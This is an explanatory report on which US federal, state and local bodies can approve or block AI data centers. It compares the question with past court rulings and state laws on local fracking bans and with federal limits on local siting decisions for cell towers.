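# Federal, state or local: who should be able to block AI data centers in the United States

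## The approvals an AI data center needs and who gives them

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses specialized chips for training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models. No single agency in the United States licenses one. The developer needs approvals from a county or city, several state agencies, an electric utility and sometimes federal agencies. In 2026, federal, state and local officials are disputing who may refuse a project. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that a Utah county voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre project over local protests, while New York's governor ordered a temporary halt to new data center construction across the state.

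Developers and regulators size these facilities by electricity demand, in megawatts (MW). Floor area is a poor guide because the usual threshold for a "hyperscale" facility is 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, but some cover a million square feet or more, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report by Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026). Roughly half of the electricity runs the computers, and cooling takes about another 40%. A 500 MW campus running at full load all year would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, a little over 2% of what all US data centers used in 2024. Those data centers used 4.7% of US electricity that year, and a Department of Energy study projects between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030.

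A data center's power demand also determines which officials get involved. Smaller data centers usually connect to a utility's local distribution lines, while those that need several hundred megawatts connect to the high-voltage transmission system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). In Utah, a project that expects to reach 100 MW within five years falls under separate power-supply rules, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026). Data centers that use more power also need more backup generators, which require air permits, and more cooling. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100 MW facility may directly consume as much water in a day as 2,600 households, though the figure varies considerably with the cooling method.

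### One campus, approval by approval

A hypothetical 500 MW campus on private farmland with some wetland, in a county that has zoning, would face several veto points, meaning bodies whose refusal is enough to stop the project whatever the others decide. Other bodies could only attach conditions or delay the project. The table shows the powers each body usually has, though these vary with state law.

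| Approval | Who decides | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special permit | County or city | Stops the project: a true veto point |
| Building and fire permits | Local officials | Sends the plans back for correction |
| Air permits | State or local agency, under federal law | Usually forces a change of equipment or running hours |
| Water supply and sewage | Local utilities; the state for wells and river intakes | Varies: some utilities must serve, some may decline |
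| Electricity service and interconnection | Utility or grid operator; state utility commission | Usually delays the project, sometimes for years |
| Filling wetlands | US Army Corps of Engineers, with a state certificate | Stops that layout, unless the developer avoids the wetland |
| Use of federal land | The agency that manages the land | Stops the project on that land |
| Federal money | The funding agency | Costs the project the money only |

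Zoning normally comes first. A zoning ordinance divides a county or city into districts and lists the uses each district allows. McElfish (2024), of the Environmental Law Institute, describes three ways an ordinance can treat data centers. If it allows them in a district "by right", staff check the plans against written standards and nobody votes. If it allows them by special exception (called a conditional use or special permit in other places), the developer must go through a hearing, and approval can come with conditions. If it does not allow them, the developer has to ask the local legislature to rezone the land.

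The farmland campus will probably need rezoning. The county has the most power over this decision because the elected board is making policy, which courts seldom second-guess. A county gives up its veto when it writes an ordinance that allows data centers by right. AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, a guide from an advocacy group critical of the industry, argues that by-right approval also prevents local governments from attaching conditions. By-right approval can mean no public hearing. In Utah, a planning commission must hold a hearing on a change to land-use policy, but state law generally requires none when staff apply existing standards.

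A campus this size also needs air permits, even if it never generates its own everyday power. Backing up its full load would take about 200 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each. The Clean Air Act requires a construction permit (New Source Review) for generators and power plants whose potential emissions pass set thresholds, and an operating permit (Title V) for the larger sources. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under plans that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its environment department listed 184 existing construction permits for them, the vast majority for diesel backup. These generators usually count as minor sources because their owners expect to run them only in an outage.

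An air agency can refuse a permit, and construction cannot start without one. But the agency considers only emissions, so a developer can usually satisfy it by buying cleaner engines or accepting a cap on running hours. The time a permit takes may matter more than the outcome. Utah allows at least 30 days for public comment on a draft approval, and some projects there must first monitor the local air, which can add about a year.

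Data centers need fewer formal approvals for water than its prominence in local politics would suggest. Public water systems supply an estimated 97% of the water that US data centers use on site. Many states require these systems to serve any customer in their area if they have the capacity and the water rights, while other states let them decline certain users. A developer who wants to use wells or a river intake instead needs whatever permission state water law requires, because Congress has generally left water allocation to the states. Most data centers send their wastewater to a public sewage plant. EPA has set no national discharge standards for the industry, so the plant's operator may set its own limits and require a data center to treat or store its wastewater first.

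Electricity is the hardest approval to classify. Early in the twentieth century, states gave utilities local monopolies in exchange for state control of their rates and a duty to serve everyone in their territory. A utility therefore has no general right to turn a data center away. But it studies each large new customer, in a process called interconnection, to see whether the added demand would threaten the system in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year. If it would, the customer waits for new power plants or lines, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. A developer in a hurry to open may treat that wait as a refusal. In some states the energy commission also decides where large users may connect, which lets it dictate where data centers go, as The Regulatory Review points out.

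The campus could try to avoid the queue by building its own power plant. According to one industry count that Lawson and colleagues cite, developers intend to do this for a quarter of planned data center capacity, though only about 2% of the announced self-supply was running by mid-2026. The plant would need other approvals. The Federal Power Act leaves most decisions about where to build power plants to the states, and gas turbines that run all day face stricter air rules than emergency engines. In Maryland the developer may need a certificate from the state's Public Service Commission, according to the Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026). This industry checklist also covers endangered species, historic sites and a permit for roadside trees.

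Federal agencies get involved only when something about the site or design requires it. On dry private land with grid power, the campus might need no permit directly from any of them. But the site has a wetland, and the Clean Water Act requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers before a builder puts fill into protected waters. If the loss is half an acre or less, the developer may qualify for a standing nationwide permit, which the Corps confirmed in 2026 covers data centers. For larger losses, the Corps reviews the site individually, as it did for 21 data center permits between 2009 and July 2026.

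Federal law also lets a state block a wetland permit, because the Corps cannot issue one until the state certifies that the discharge will meet water quality rules or waives certification. Near a coast, a state can also object that a federally permitted project conflicts with its coastal plan, which blocks the permit unless the Secretary of Commerce overrides the objection. A nuclear reactor on the campus would need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a new interstate gas pipeline would need a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. President Trump's orders aim to speed up the federal steps (Seggos 2026, *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth*), but faster federal approvals would not make a county rezone land.

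### Where the powers come from

A county gets its power to refuse a data center from the state. States hold the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks. They pass part of it to localities through enabling statutes, most of which are based on a model act that a federal advisory committee drafted in the 1920s. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926). Under that decision, a zoning choice stands if its validity is "fairly debatable", so a judge is unlikely to overturn a board's vote against a data center.

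*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) explains the two doctrines that determine how much a locality may do without asking the state. Under Dillon's Rule, named after the Iowa judge who stated it in 1868, a locality has only the powers that the state has granted, expressly or by necessary implication, or that are essential to its purposes, and courts resolve doubts against the locality. About 31 states apply some form of this rule. Under home rule, a locality may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two. Michigan gives its cities home rule but holds its townships to Dillon's Rule, so a city and a neighbouring township can pass the same ordinance under different doctrines.

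Virginia follows Dillon's Rule strictly, and in 1975 its Supreme Court struck down a Fairfax County freeze on development filings because no statute authorised one. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not pause applications either, so it ended by-right approval instead, which was slower.

Home rule also has limits. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the US Supreme Court described municipalities as agencies whose powers a state may withdraw "at its pleasure". Bommarito concludes that home rule does not protect a locality once the legislature decides to override it. That is probably right generally, though a state constitution that grants home rule directly can give a city more grounds to contest the override.

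Congress has no general zoning power and can act only under a power the Constitution lists. It could use its power over interstate commerce to regulate where and how companies build data centers. Lower courts have widely treated the internet as part of interstate commerce, but no court has decided whether data centers are too, according to the outlet Legis1's summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report. Analysts interviewed for *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple* (Davidson, 2026) also called the reach of federal authority over data centers untested.

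Under its spending power, Congress can attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly and leaves states a genuine option to decline, but it cannot order state officials to carry out its policy. Its authority is strongest on federal land, where it comes from the Constitution's Property Clause. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* calls that authority plenary, or complete.

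### Preemption, minimums and maximums

A federal law within Congress's powers can displace state and local law. This is called preemption, as is a state law's displacement of a county's law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes express, field and conflict preemption. Express preemption is written into the statute, as in the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars state laws related to airline prices, routes and services. Field preemption happens when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves states no room, as with the equipment on railway locomotives. Conflict preemption happens when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court found such an obstacle in a state-law claim that a car should have had an airbag,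 because a federal rule deliberately gave carmakers a choice.

Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless that purpose was "clear and manifest". Regulating land use is one of the oldest of these powers, so the presumption should help a county defending its zoning. However, the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law.

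A federal standard can also allow or forbid stricter local rules. If Congress limited generator noise at a data center's property line, for example, it could set a minimum standard, which would let a county require quieter generators, or a maximum standard, which would not. The Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act mostly set minimum standards, and their savings clauses preserve states' authority to set stricter ones.

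### Moratoria and vested rights

A county whose ordinance isn't ready for a 500 MW campus may want to adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on accepting or approving applications for a type of development. Unlike a ban, a moratorium ends, and the government uses the time to study the problem and write rules. By April 2026, localities had adopted more than 200 moratoriums on data centers, renewable energy and batteries, by Bommarito's count, enough to make them a national issue.

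The power to zone does not automatically include the power to impose a moratorium. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota grant local governments that power by statute. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2001 that the power to enact a zoning ordinance does not necessarily include the power to suspend one (Columbia Law School, *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*).

The Fifth Amendment adds a limit by requiring compensation when government takes private property, and a regulation can go far enough to count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that a pause of about 32 months on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's investment expectations and the character of the government's action. A short pause is fairly safe from a takings claim if the county uses it to plan, but much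 less safe if the county keeps renewing it without making progress.

The developer's main protection is the vested right, a claim to finish a project under the rules in force when the government permitted it. If a county rezones the farmland, issues the building permits and then elects a hostile board, a new moratorium will generally not apply to the project. If the developer has only bought the land and filed an application, whether the moratorium applies depends on the state, because states differ on when the right vests.

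This timing matters to both sides, and so do the reasons a government may give for refusing. Some states now let localities decide but shorten their deadlines and limit the grounds for rejecting a project. A county board voting on the farmland campus can cite noise, traffic or the loss of the fields. It is much less clear that the board could refuse because of electricity bills three counties away, or because of what the AI models inside might do. The dispute over data centers is therefore about both who may reject a project and on what grounds.

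## Fracking bans: cities against states

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas trapped in rock. Crews inject fluid and sand into a well at high pressure to crack the rock, and the sand keeps the cracks open. Together with horizontal drilling, fracking brought wells to places that had never had any, and many of those places tried to keep them out. *Where Oil Is King* (Van de Biezenbos, 2017) puts the number of local bans at more than 400. As with data centers, the state and some landowners stood to make money, while neighbors had to deal with trucks, noise and worries about water.

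The federal government mostly stayed out of disputes over local fracking bans. Federal, state and local agencies all oversee coal, hydropower and nuclear power, but fracking gets little federal oversight, as van de Biezenbos points out. In 2016 a federal judge struck down a West Virginia county's ban on disposing of fracking waste, partly on federal grounds, but towns mostly fought their own state governments in state courts, over state statutes and constitutions. A ruling in one state does not bind courts in another, and the leading rulings disagree.

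| Place and year of ruling | What the locality did | What state law provided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson Township, Pennsylvania (2013) | Kept its own zoning | Localities must allow most drilling operations in every zoning district | State law fell |
| Dryden, New York (2014) | Banned all gas activity through zoning | State law supersedes local laws on "regulation" of the industry | Ban stood |
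| Munroe Falls, Ohio (2015) | Required local permits, fees and a hearing | State has sole authority over permits and well locations | Local rules fell |
| Longmont, Colorado (2016) | Banned fracking in its charter | Each oil and gas pool may produce at its maximum efficient rate | Ban fell |
| Fort Collins, Colorado (2016) | Paused fracking for five years | Same as Longmont | Moratorium fell |
| Monterey County, California (2023) | Banned new wells | State official must allow all methods that raise production | Ban fell |

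### Zoning or regulating the industry?

The towns' clearest win was *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in June 2014. Dryden is a rural town above the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing formation under parts of New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia. An energy company, Norse, and its predecessors began leasing land there in 2006. The town's zoning ordinance already prohibited any use it did not list, but in August 2011 the town board voted unanimously to explicitly ban all oil and gas exploration, extraction and storage. Norse sued, relying on a clause in the state's oil and gas law that superseded local laws "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries", except for local powers over roads and property taxes.

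The court read the clause narrowly, though the text seemed to favor Norse. In a 1987 case about a gravel mine, it had ruled that a similar clause displaced local rules on how a company mines but not zoning that limits where mining happens. The court now applied the same distinction to gas.

Norse reasonably replied that the legislature would have had no need to exempt roads and taxes if the clause covered only the running of wells. The court answered that limits on truck trips, and taxes based on how much a well produces, do affect how a company operates. It also pointed to New York's laws on hazardous waste sites and casinos. When the legislature wanted to override zoning in those laws, it mentioned zoning, and it usually made the state consider local impacts in return. The oil and gas law neither mentioned zoning nor required the state to consider local impacts.

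Norse also argued that a town could confine drilling to certain districts but not ban it altogether. Two of the seven New York Court of Appeals judges agreed (*In the Matter of Mark S. Wallach*). Judge Pigott's dissent called the ordinances regulation of an industry "under the pretext of zoning", because they imposed a blanket ban without marking out any zones. The majority relied on a 1996 precedent that a town with minerals does not have to allow mining anywhere. The dissent has some force, because a town that forbids an activity everywhere leaves the state nothing to regulate there. Colorado's court reasoned similarly two years later.

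All of the New York judges accepted that the legislature could have taken away the towns' power, but the majority required it to say so clearly. Ohio's legislature had come closer to doing that. A 2004 law gave the state "sole and exclusive authority" over the permitting, location and spacing of wells, and barred localities from using their remaining powers in ways that unfairly impede drilling.

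Munroe Falls, Ohio, regulated drilling without banning it. Its ordinances, dating from 1980 to 1995, required drillers to get a zoning certificate, pay a fee, post a bond, wait, and go through a public hearing. Beck Energy got a state permit in 2011 and started drilling without meeting these requirements. The Ohio Supreme Court sided with the company by four votes to three, according to Court News Ohio's *City’s Drilling Ordinances Clash with State Oil and Gas Law*. The lead opinion held that a city cannot restrict an activity that a state permit allows.

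Only three justices signed that opinion, however. Justice O'Donnell, who supplied the fourth vote, wrote that the case left open whether a city could use ordinary zoning to limit wells to certain districts. New York's distinction between regulating how wells operate and where they go might still apply in Ohio. But that argument would be hard to win, because the Ohio statute gives the state control over both.

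### Bans that conflict with the state's goals

The Colorado Supreme Court ruled against Longmont's fracking ban in *City of Longmont v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass’n* (2016), although the city had seemed to have a stronger legal position than Dryden. Residents had voted in 2012 to add the ban to the city charter. Colorado's constitution protects home-rule cities unusually well, because their ordinances prevail over conflicting state statutes on purely local matters. The state's oil and gas law had no clause displacing local rules, and a 1994 amendment left local land-use powers unchanged.

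The court found that fracking was not a purely local matter, partly because underground pools of oil and gas cross city limits. A ban above one part of a pool can waste oil and gas and change how much each owner gets from the rest. The court also worried that other cities would copy Longmont until the state had a ban in practice. But because zoning is traditionally a local power, the court treated fracking as a matter of "mixed" state and local concern. A city may legislate on such matters, but state law prevails in a conflict.

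The court next looked for a conflict by asking whether the ban would "materially impede or destroy a state interest". The legislature wanted each pool to be able to "produce up to its maximum efficient rate of production", subject to limits that included public health and the environment. A state commission had written detailed fracking rules on matters from chemical disclosure to the location of waste pits. A company could follow all of them and still be unable to frack in Longmont, so the court held that state law preempted the ban.

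The judges reached this result by comparing the text of the state and local laws. They considered it irrelevant whether companies could frack safely in Longmont, so better evidence of harm would not have helped the city. The ban's supporters also cited the state constitution's right to seek safety. The court replied that their reading would prevent the state from ever overriding a local rule that concerned safety.

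On the same day, the Colorado Supreme Court struck down a fracking moratorium in *City of Fort Collins v. Colo. Oil and Gas Ass'n* (2016). In 2013, Fort Collins voters had approved a five-year pause to study fracking's effects on health and property values. The city argued that a temporary pause was a normal planning tool, but the court considered five years "different in kind" from a brief pause. It contrasted the moratorium with a ten-month halt to building in a casino district, the subject of an earlier case, and cited a state law that limits certain county moratoria to six months. It also noted that companies frack virtually all of Colorado's wells, so a freeze upset the status quo instead of preserving it. The court took no position on a "materially shorter" moratorium.

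Fort Collins lost because its fracking moratorium conflicted with state law. That is a separate test from the takings question in *Tahoe-Sierra*, so a county's moratorium on data centers can pass one and fail the other.

A Colorado court nearly ruled on a shorter moratorium. The attorney general sued Boulder County in February 2017, saying that the county had already had five years to write its rules. The county replied that its current moratorium was much shorter than Fort Collins's. The moratorium expired on May 1 and the judge dismissed the case, according to Ballotpedia's *Energy infrastructure preemption conflicts between state and local governments* (2021).

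California's case depended on a more specific statute. In 2016, 56% of voters in Monterey County approved Measure Z, which barred new oil and gas wells, according to Legal Planet's *California Supreme Court Finds County Ordinance Limiting Oil Gas Development Preempted* (2023). The measure also banned fracking, but the trial court dismissed the challenge to that ban because nobody in the county was fracking. State law directs California's oil and gas supervisor to let operators "utilize all methods and practices" that the supervisor thinks will increase production. In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. County of Monterey* (2023), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that a county contradicts this law when it permanently forbids certain methods throughout its territory.

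The measure's supporters had called it a land-use ordinance, but the trial court rejected that label, according to Legal Newsline's *County's Ban on Drilling for Oil, Natural Gas Struck Down*. The Supreme Court's holding was narrow. Localities could still require permits for drilling or confine it to particular districts, as the law firm Abbott & Kindermann's *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. County of Monterey* explains. In 2024 the legislature changed the law by passing Assembly Bill 3233, which allows cities and counties to limit or prohibit oil and gas operations.

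### Pennsylvania's limits on the state

In Pennsylvania, the state acted first. Its legislature passed Act 13 in 2012 to speed up drilling in the Marcellus Shale. The act declared that state environmental law occupied the whole field of oil and gas regulation. It required localities to allow most drilling operations in every zoning district, including residential ones. It also barred them from setting stricter rules than the state's and gave them deadlines for reviewing proposals.

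Robinson Township and others sued, and in December 2013 the state's Supreme Court struck down these provisions four to two. Three of the four justices in the majority relied on the state constitution's Environmental Rights Amendment, which voters approved four to one and which took effect in 1971. The amendment makes the state a trustee of public natural resources for present and future generations. The three justices reasoned that localities share the state's duties as trustee, so the legislature cannot take away the powers they need to carry them out. They also objected that Act 13 would burden some communities much more heavily than others. *The Pennsylvania Supreme Court’s Robinson Township Decision*, a commentary by a legal scholar whose work the lead opinion cites, calls that opinion the first detailed account of the amendment's principles by any Pennsylvania court.

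The fourth justice, Max Baer, also found the provisions invalid, but for a different reason. He wrote that zoning has to protect landowners' quiet enjoyment of their property, and that only local governments can do this properly in a large and varied state. He concluded that the legislature had forced localities to violate their own residents' right to due process. *Robinson Township Revisited* (2016), by the law firm Babst Calland, explains that a majority agreed the provisions were invalid but no majority agreed on why.

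In his dissent from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's decision in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, Justice Eakin argued that localities get their land-use powers from the legislature, which can take them back. He also argued that the state could not balance energy against the environment by "giving 2,500 vetoes to local governments". He thought companies would extract the gas anyway, so the legislature only had to decide how.

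Supporters of Longmont's ban cited the Pennsylvania ruling, but the Colorado Supreme Court rejected the comparison because Colorado's constitution has no similar amendment. Most counties that want to block a data center would face the same problem. Baer's reasoning could be useful in more states, since due process is a much more common guarantee, but it was the view of one justice.

The ruling did not always help opponents of drilling. Allegheny Township, also in Pennsylvania, allowed fracking in all of its zoning districts, and some residents sued. A state appeals court upheld the township's decision in 2018, reasoning that the state regulates how companies frack while localities choose where. The state Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2019.

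### Why similar bans met different fates

Dryden, New York, and Longmont, Colorado, banned much the same thing. Two energy lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2016), a group that favors business, say the New York and Colorado courts interpreted substantially the same language and reached opposite results. This is partly right. Both states' statutes aimed to prevent waste and get more oil and gas out of the ground, but there were differences that help explain the outcomes.

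The main difference is that New York's law had a clause about local laws and Colorado's did not. Under New York precedent, when a law has such a clause, the court interprets it and does not look for an implied conflict. Dryden therefore had to show only that the clause did not cover zoning. Colorado's court had no clause to interpret, so it asked whether the ban got in the way of the state's goals, which was a much easier test for the industry to meet. Oddly, a clause that the legislature wrote to limit local power left New York's towns better off than Colorado's cities.

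New York's judges also started with a presumption in favor of local zoning and would not overturn it without a "clear expression" of the legislature's intent. Colorado's court gave the city no comparable advantage once it had decided that fracking was not a purely local matter.

The two legislatures also stated different goals. New York's law originally aimed to "foster, encourage and promote" oil and gas development, but in 1978 the legislature replaced those words with "regulate" and moved the promotion of energy to another statute. Colorado's law still had a production target when the Colorado court ruled. New York's change made a drilling ban easier to reconcile with the statute, though it is not clear how much this mattered to the New York court, which recounted the change without resting its decision on it.

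These differences are mostly in wording, which a legislature can change. The Washington Legal Foundation authors predicted that states wanting to override local governments would learn from Ohio and do it expressly. West Virginia's data center law expressly overrides localities.

### Legislatures respond

Residents of Denton, Texas, a city on a productive shale formation, voted to ban fracking in November 2014. On May 18, 2015, Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which overrode such bans, saying that Texas had to avoid a patchwork of local rules. The Denton City Council repealed the ban in June. Opponents of the repeal then tried to recall a councilman who had supported it, and lost by 71% to 29%.

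House Bill 40 prohibited bans and also limited other local rules. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Local Governments’ Lost Voice in Energy Decisions*, new rules may cover fire and emergency response, traffic, lights, noise, notice of drilling, and reasonable setbacks, meaning minimum distances between wells and buildings such as houses. They must also be "commercially reasonable", so whether a noise limit is allowed depends partly on what it costs the operator, however much the noise bothers people nearby. Older rules could stay if a city had applied them for at least five years without preventing development.

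Oklahoma passed a similar law in 2015. It allows reasonable local rules on road use, traffic, noise, odors, setbacks and fencing. North Carolina followed later that year. All three states prohibited local rules stricter than their own, according to van de Biezenbos, but Oklahoma specifically let local governments keep some traditional powers, including zoning.

In 2019, Colorado's legislature instead passed Senate Bill 19-181, which gave localities more control over where companies drill and over the effects on the surface, public safety and the environment. Supporters of Longmont's ban went back to court to revive it. In November 2020 a district judge refused, finding that the state's interest in uniform fracking rules was "strong and unchanged" after the new law. This was only a trial court decision, but it suggests that a legislature can return power over siting without returning the power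 to ban. A legislature that wants localities to have a full veto should probably say so, as California's did in 2024.

### Do bans invite preemption?

*Something Wired This Way Comes* (Zwick, 2024), an article in a journal for urban planners, applies this history to data centers, using field work with municipal planners in five Marcellus Shale states. Zwick argues that AI data centers burden localities much as fracking did, with heavy water use, constant noise, damaged roads and few permanent jobs, while local governments pay for infrastructure and states collect the revenue. Zwick recommends treating data centers as heavy industry and regulating them with targeted rules, because bans invite state preemption and targeted rules have lasted.

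Longmont provides some of the best evidence for this. The city had detailed drilling regulations as well as the voters' ban, and the state sued over both. The state and the industry dropped the suit over the regulations in October 2014 and agreed never to bring another, according to the City of Longmont's *Colorado Supreme Court Overturns Longmont’s Fracking Restrictions*. The regulations were still in effect when the court struck down the ban in 2016. This is close to a controlled comparison because the city, its opponents and the industry were the same in both disputes. But the regulations survived because of a settlement, and no court ruled on them.

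The state laws also support Zwick to some extent. Texas and Oklahoma both prohibited bans but allowed rules on noise, traffic and setbacks. The court in Monterey's case left room for permits and zoning. A county considering a ban might also overlook the harm to other local governments. Denton's vote led to a law that limited new drilling rules in every Texas city, including cities that had never tried a ban.

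The rest of the record is less favorable to local governments. Munroe Falls had the kind of targeted rules that Zwick recommends, and it lost. A federal appeals court also stopped Shreveport, Louisiana, from keeping wells at least 1,000 feet from its drinking water supply. In another Louisiana case, courts found that state law preempted a parish's zoning ordinances, and the state's Supreme Court declined by four votes to three to hear an appeal. Pennsylvania's legislature passed Act 13, which overrode ordinary zoning, to speed up drilling across the state.

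Dryden's ban, meanwhile, survived in court. Six months after the ruling, in December 2014, New York announced a statewide ban on high-volume fracking (Bailly, 2015).

Zwick's warning about bans seems to fit Texas better than the Marcellus states, where the field work took place. Ohio's law dates from 2004, before the shale boom reached the region, and Act 13 was a response to rapid drilling. Colorado and California also complicate the warning, because their legislatures gave localities more power after courts struck down local bans. A ban puts pressure on the legislature to act, and it may side with either the industry or the localities. A county should therefore study its own legislature before adopting a ban. Targeted rules are usually safer, but they are still at risk where the state claims exclusive control by statute.

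### How data centers differ from gas wells

Zwick accepts that the comparison has limits. The biggest is that a developer can build a data center in many places but can extract gas only where it is found. The Longmont ruling depended heavily on geology, because the court was concerned about wasted oil and gas and about owners who share a pool that crosses the city limits. Those concerns don't apply when a county refuses a 500 MW campus, because the developer can take the same chips and investment to another county.

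Data center bans also affect landowners differently than fracking bans do. An owner who cannot drill may lose the whole value of the gas under the land, while a farmer who cannot sell to a data center developer misses out on a high price but still has a farm. If the project moves to another county in the same state, a landowner there gets the money. This weakens the argument that a local ban destroys property value the state ought to protect, at least when only one locality has a ban.

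The Colorado court's concern about copycat bans applies equally to data centers. One county's refusal does a state little harm if the next county accepts the project, but a great deal if every county refuses. This is a realistic worry because so many local moratoriums are already in place.

Data centers also lack the kind of state regulation that defeated Longmont's fracking ban. The ban conflicted with Colorado's oil and gas statute, which had a production goal, and with a state commission's detailed rules on fracking. Most states have no comparable system for data centers, whose approvals are spread across zoning boards, air agencies and utilities. A developer could argue that a state tax break for data centers shows a state interest in having them built, but that is a much weaker basis for preemption than detailed regulation. In most states, then, a county's refusal would probably survive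 a preemption challenge until the legislature passed a law aimed at data centers.

A legislature that wants data centers may have more reason to pass such a law than one that wanted fracking. Gas left in the ground is still there if the state changes its mind, so New York could lift its ban and allow drilling later. A data center that goes to another state takes its tax revenue and construction jobs with it, and probably won't come back. But a legislature that dislikes data centers has less to lose by siding with its counties, because it gives up no natural resource. Eakin's point that the gas will come out of the ground anyway has no equivalent for any particular data center site.

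## Cell towers: local decisions under federal limits

Congress chose a middle course for cell towers, whereas one level of government won outright in most of the fracking cases. Counties and cities still decide where a tower may go, but since 1996 federal law has limited how long they can take and which reasons they can give, and has set rules for how they explain a refusal. A process limit is a higher-level rule of this kind, which leaves the decision with the local body but restricts its timing, grounds and form.

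The mid-1990s dispute over cell towers resembled today's over data centers. Companies had bought licenses for new mobile phone services and needed thousands of towers, which many towns did not want. The House of Representatives passed a bill requiring the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and radio services, to write national rules for siting towers. The final law, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, dropped that plan and instead added section 332(c)(7) to the Communications Act.

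### What section 332(c)(7) requires

The section is headed "Preservation of local zoning authority". According to the text in City of Albany's *Federal Telecommunications Act of 1996*, nothing in the Communications Act affects state or local power over the placement, construction and modification of "personal wireless service facilities", except for the limits listed in the section. In practice these facilities are mostly mobile phone towers and antennas.

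A locality may not "unreasonably discriminate" between companies that offer equivalent services. Because of the word "unreasonably", a town that approved one company's tower can still refuse a rival's if it is taller or in a more sensitive place.

A locality also may not prohibit wireless service or adopt rules that "have the effect of prohibiting" it. A town-wide ban on towers clearly breaks this rule, but it is harder to say when refusing a single tower does.

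Local officials must act on an application within a reasonable time, considering its nature and scope. If they refuse it, they must do so in writing and support the decision with "substantial evidence" in a written record. The Congressional Research Service (2012) gives the usual definition of this as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support a conclusion. This standard is fairly low, so a judge reviewing the decision may uphold a refusal that the judge would not have made.

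States and localities may not regulate a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if the tower meets the FCC's emission limits. Courts read "environmental effects" to include effects on health. In *Wireless Towers*, the Tennessee planning office Knox Planning interprets the clause to mean that only the FCC may make decisions based on radiation.

A company that thinks a locality has broken these rules has 30 days to sue, and the court must hear the case quickly. If the dispute is about emissions, the company can ask the FCC for relief instead.

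### One tower, from filing to court

When a wireless company applies to build a new tower, the FCC gives the county 150 days to decide, a deadline known as a "shot clock". The limit is 90 days for adding ordinary antennas to an existing structure. According to the FCC's *Build America* (2025), which proposes new rules and describes the current ones, the clock starts when the company submits its application, even if the county considers it incomplete. If county staff tell the company within 30 days what is missing, the clock pauses until the company responds. Staff then have 10 days to object if the response leaves something out.

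At a county hearing on a cell tower, neighbors complain about the view, their home values and radiation. The board can hear the radiation complaints but cannot base its decision on them. Some federal courts also disregard a predicted fall in home values if buyers' fear of radiation would cause it. The board can reject a tower because of the view, but it needs specific evidence, such as photographs showing how far the tower would rise above the trees. In August 2025, a federal appeals court held in a case from Brevard County, Florida, that subjective opinions about a tower's appearance were not enough.

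The board votes no and issues a written denial. The company sues, probably arguing that the record lacks substantial evidence for the refusal under the county's own ordinance, and that the refusal effectively prohibits service. The second argument can succeed even if the county applied its ordinance perfectly. Several appeals courts require the company to show that it has a significant coverage gap and that its proposal is the least intrusive way to fill it. The FCC reads the federal ban on effectively prohibiting service more broadly. In its view, a locality breaks the law if it "materially inhibits" a company from improving its service, even where customers already have a signal.

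If the board had never voted, the company could have sued once the 150 days ran out. The county could then argue that this application needed more time. Judges differ on what to do about a missed deadline. In 2022 a court ordered Colonie, New York, to issue permits immediately. In 2023 another court found that Berkeley, California, had missed its deadline but put off deciding on a remedy. A company may also do everything right and still be refused late. In 2020 a court found no violation when Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected an application as incomplete on the last day of the agreed period.

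### How courts and the FCC changed the limits

In *Rancho Palos Verdes v. Abrams* (2005), the Supreme Court reduced what a wrongful refusal can cost a local government. The California city had refused to let a homeowner, Mark Abrams, use the antenna on his property commercially. A court ordered the city to grant the permit, but he also wanted damages and attorney's fees under a general civil rights statute. The justices unanimously held that section 332(c)(7) provides its own remedy, which rules out that kind of claim. A town that unlawfully refuses a tower therefore risks a court order and its own legal bills, but not a large payment to the company.

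In 2009 the FCC tightened the limits by defining a "reasonable period of time" as 90 or 150 days. The City of Arlington, Texas, and other localities argued that the agency had no power to interpret this part of the statute. City of Arlington's *Reply Brief for Petitioners* argued that Congress had set "outer boundaries" and otherwise left localities to apply their ordinary zoning rules. The history of the 1996 Act gives this some support, since Congress had considered and rejected national siting rules. But in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) the Supreme Court ruled for the agency, six to three. Courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the majority held that they should do so even when the question was how far the agency's own power extended. Chief Justice Roberts argued in dissent that courts should first decide for themselves whether Congress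 had given the agency the power to interpret the provision.

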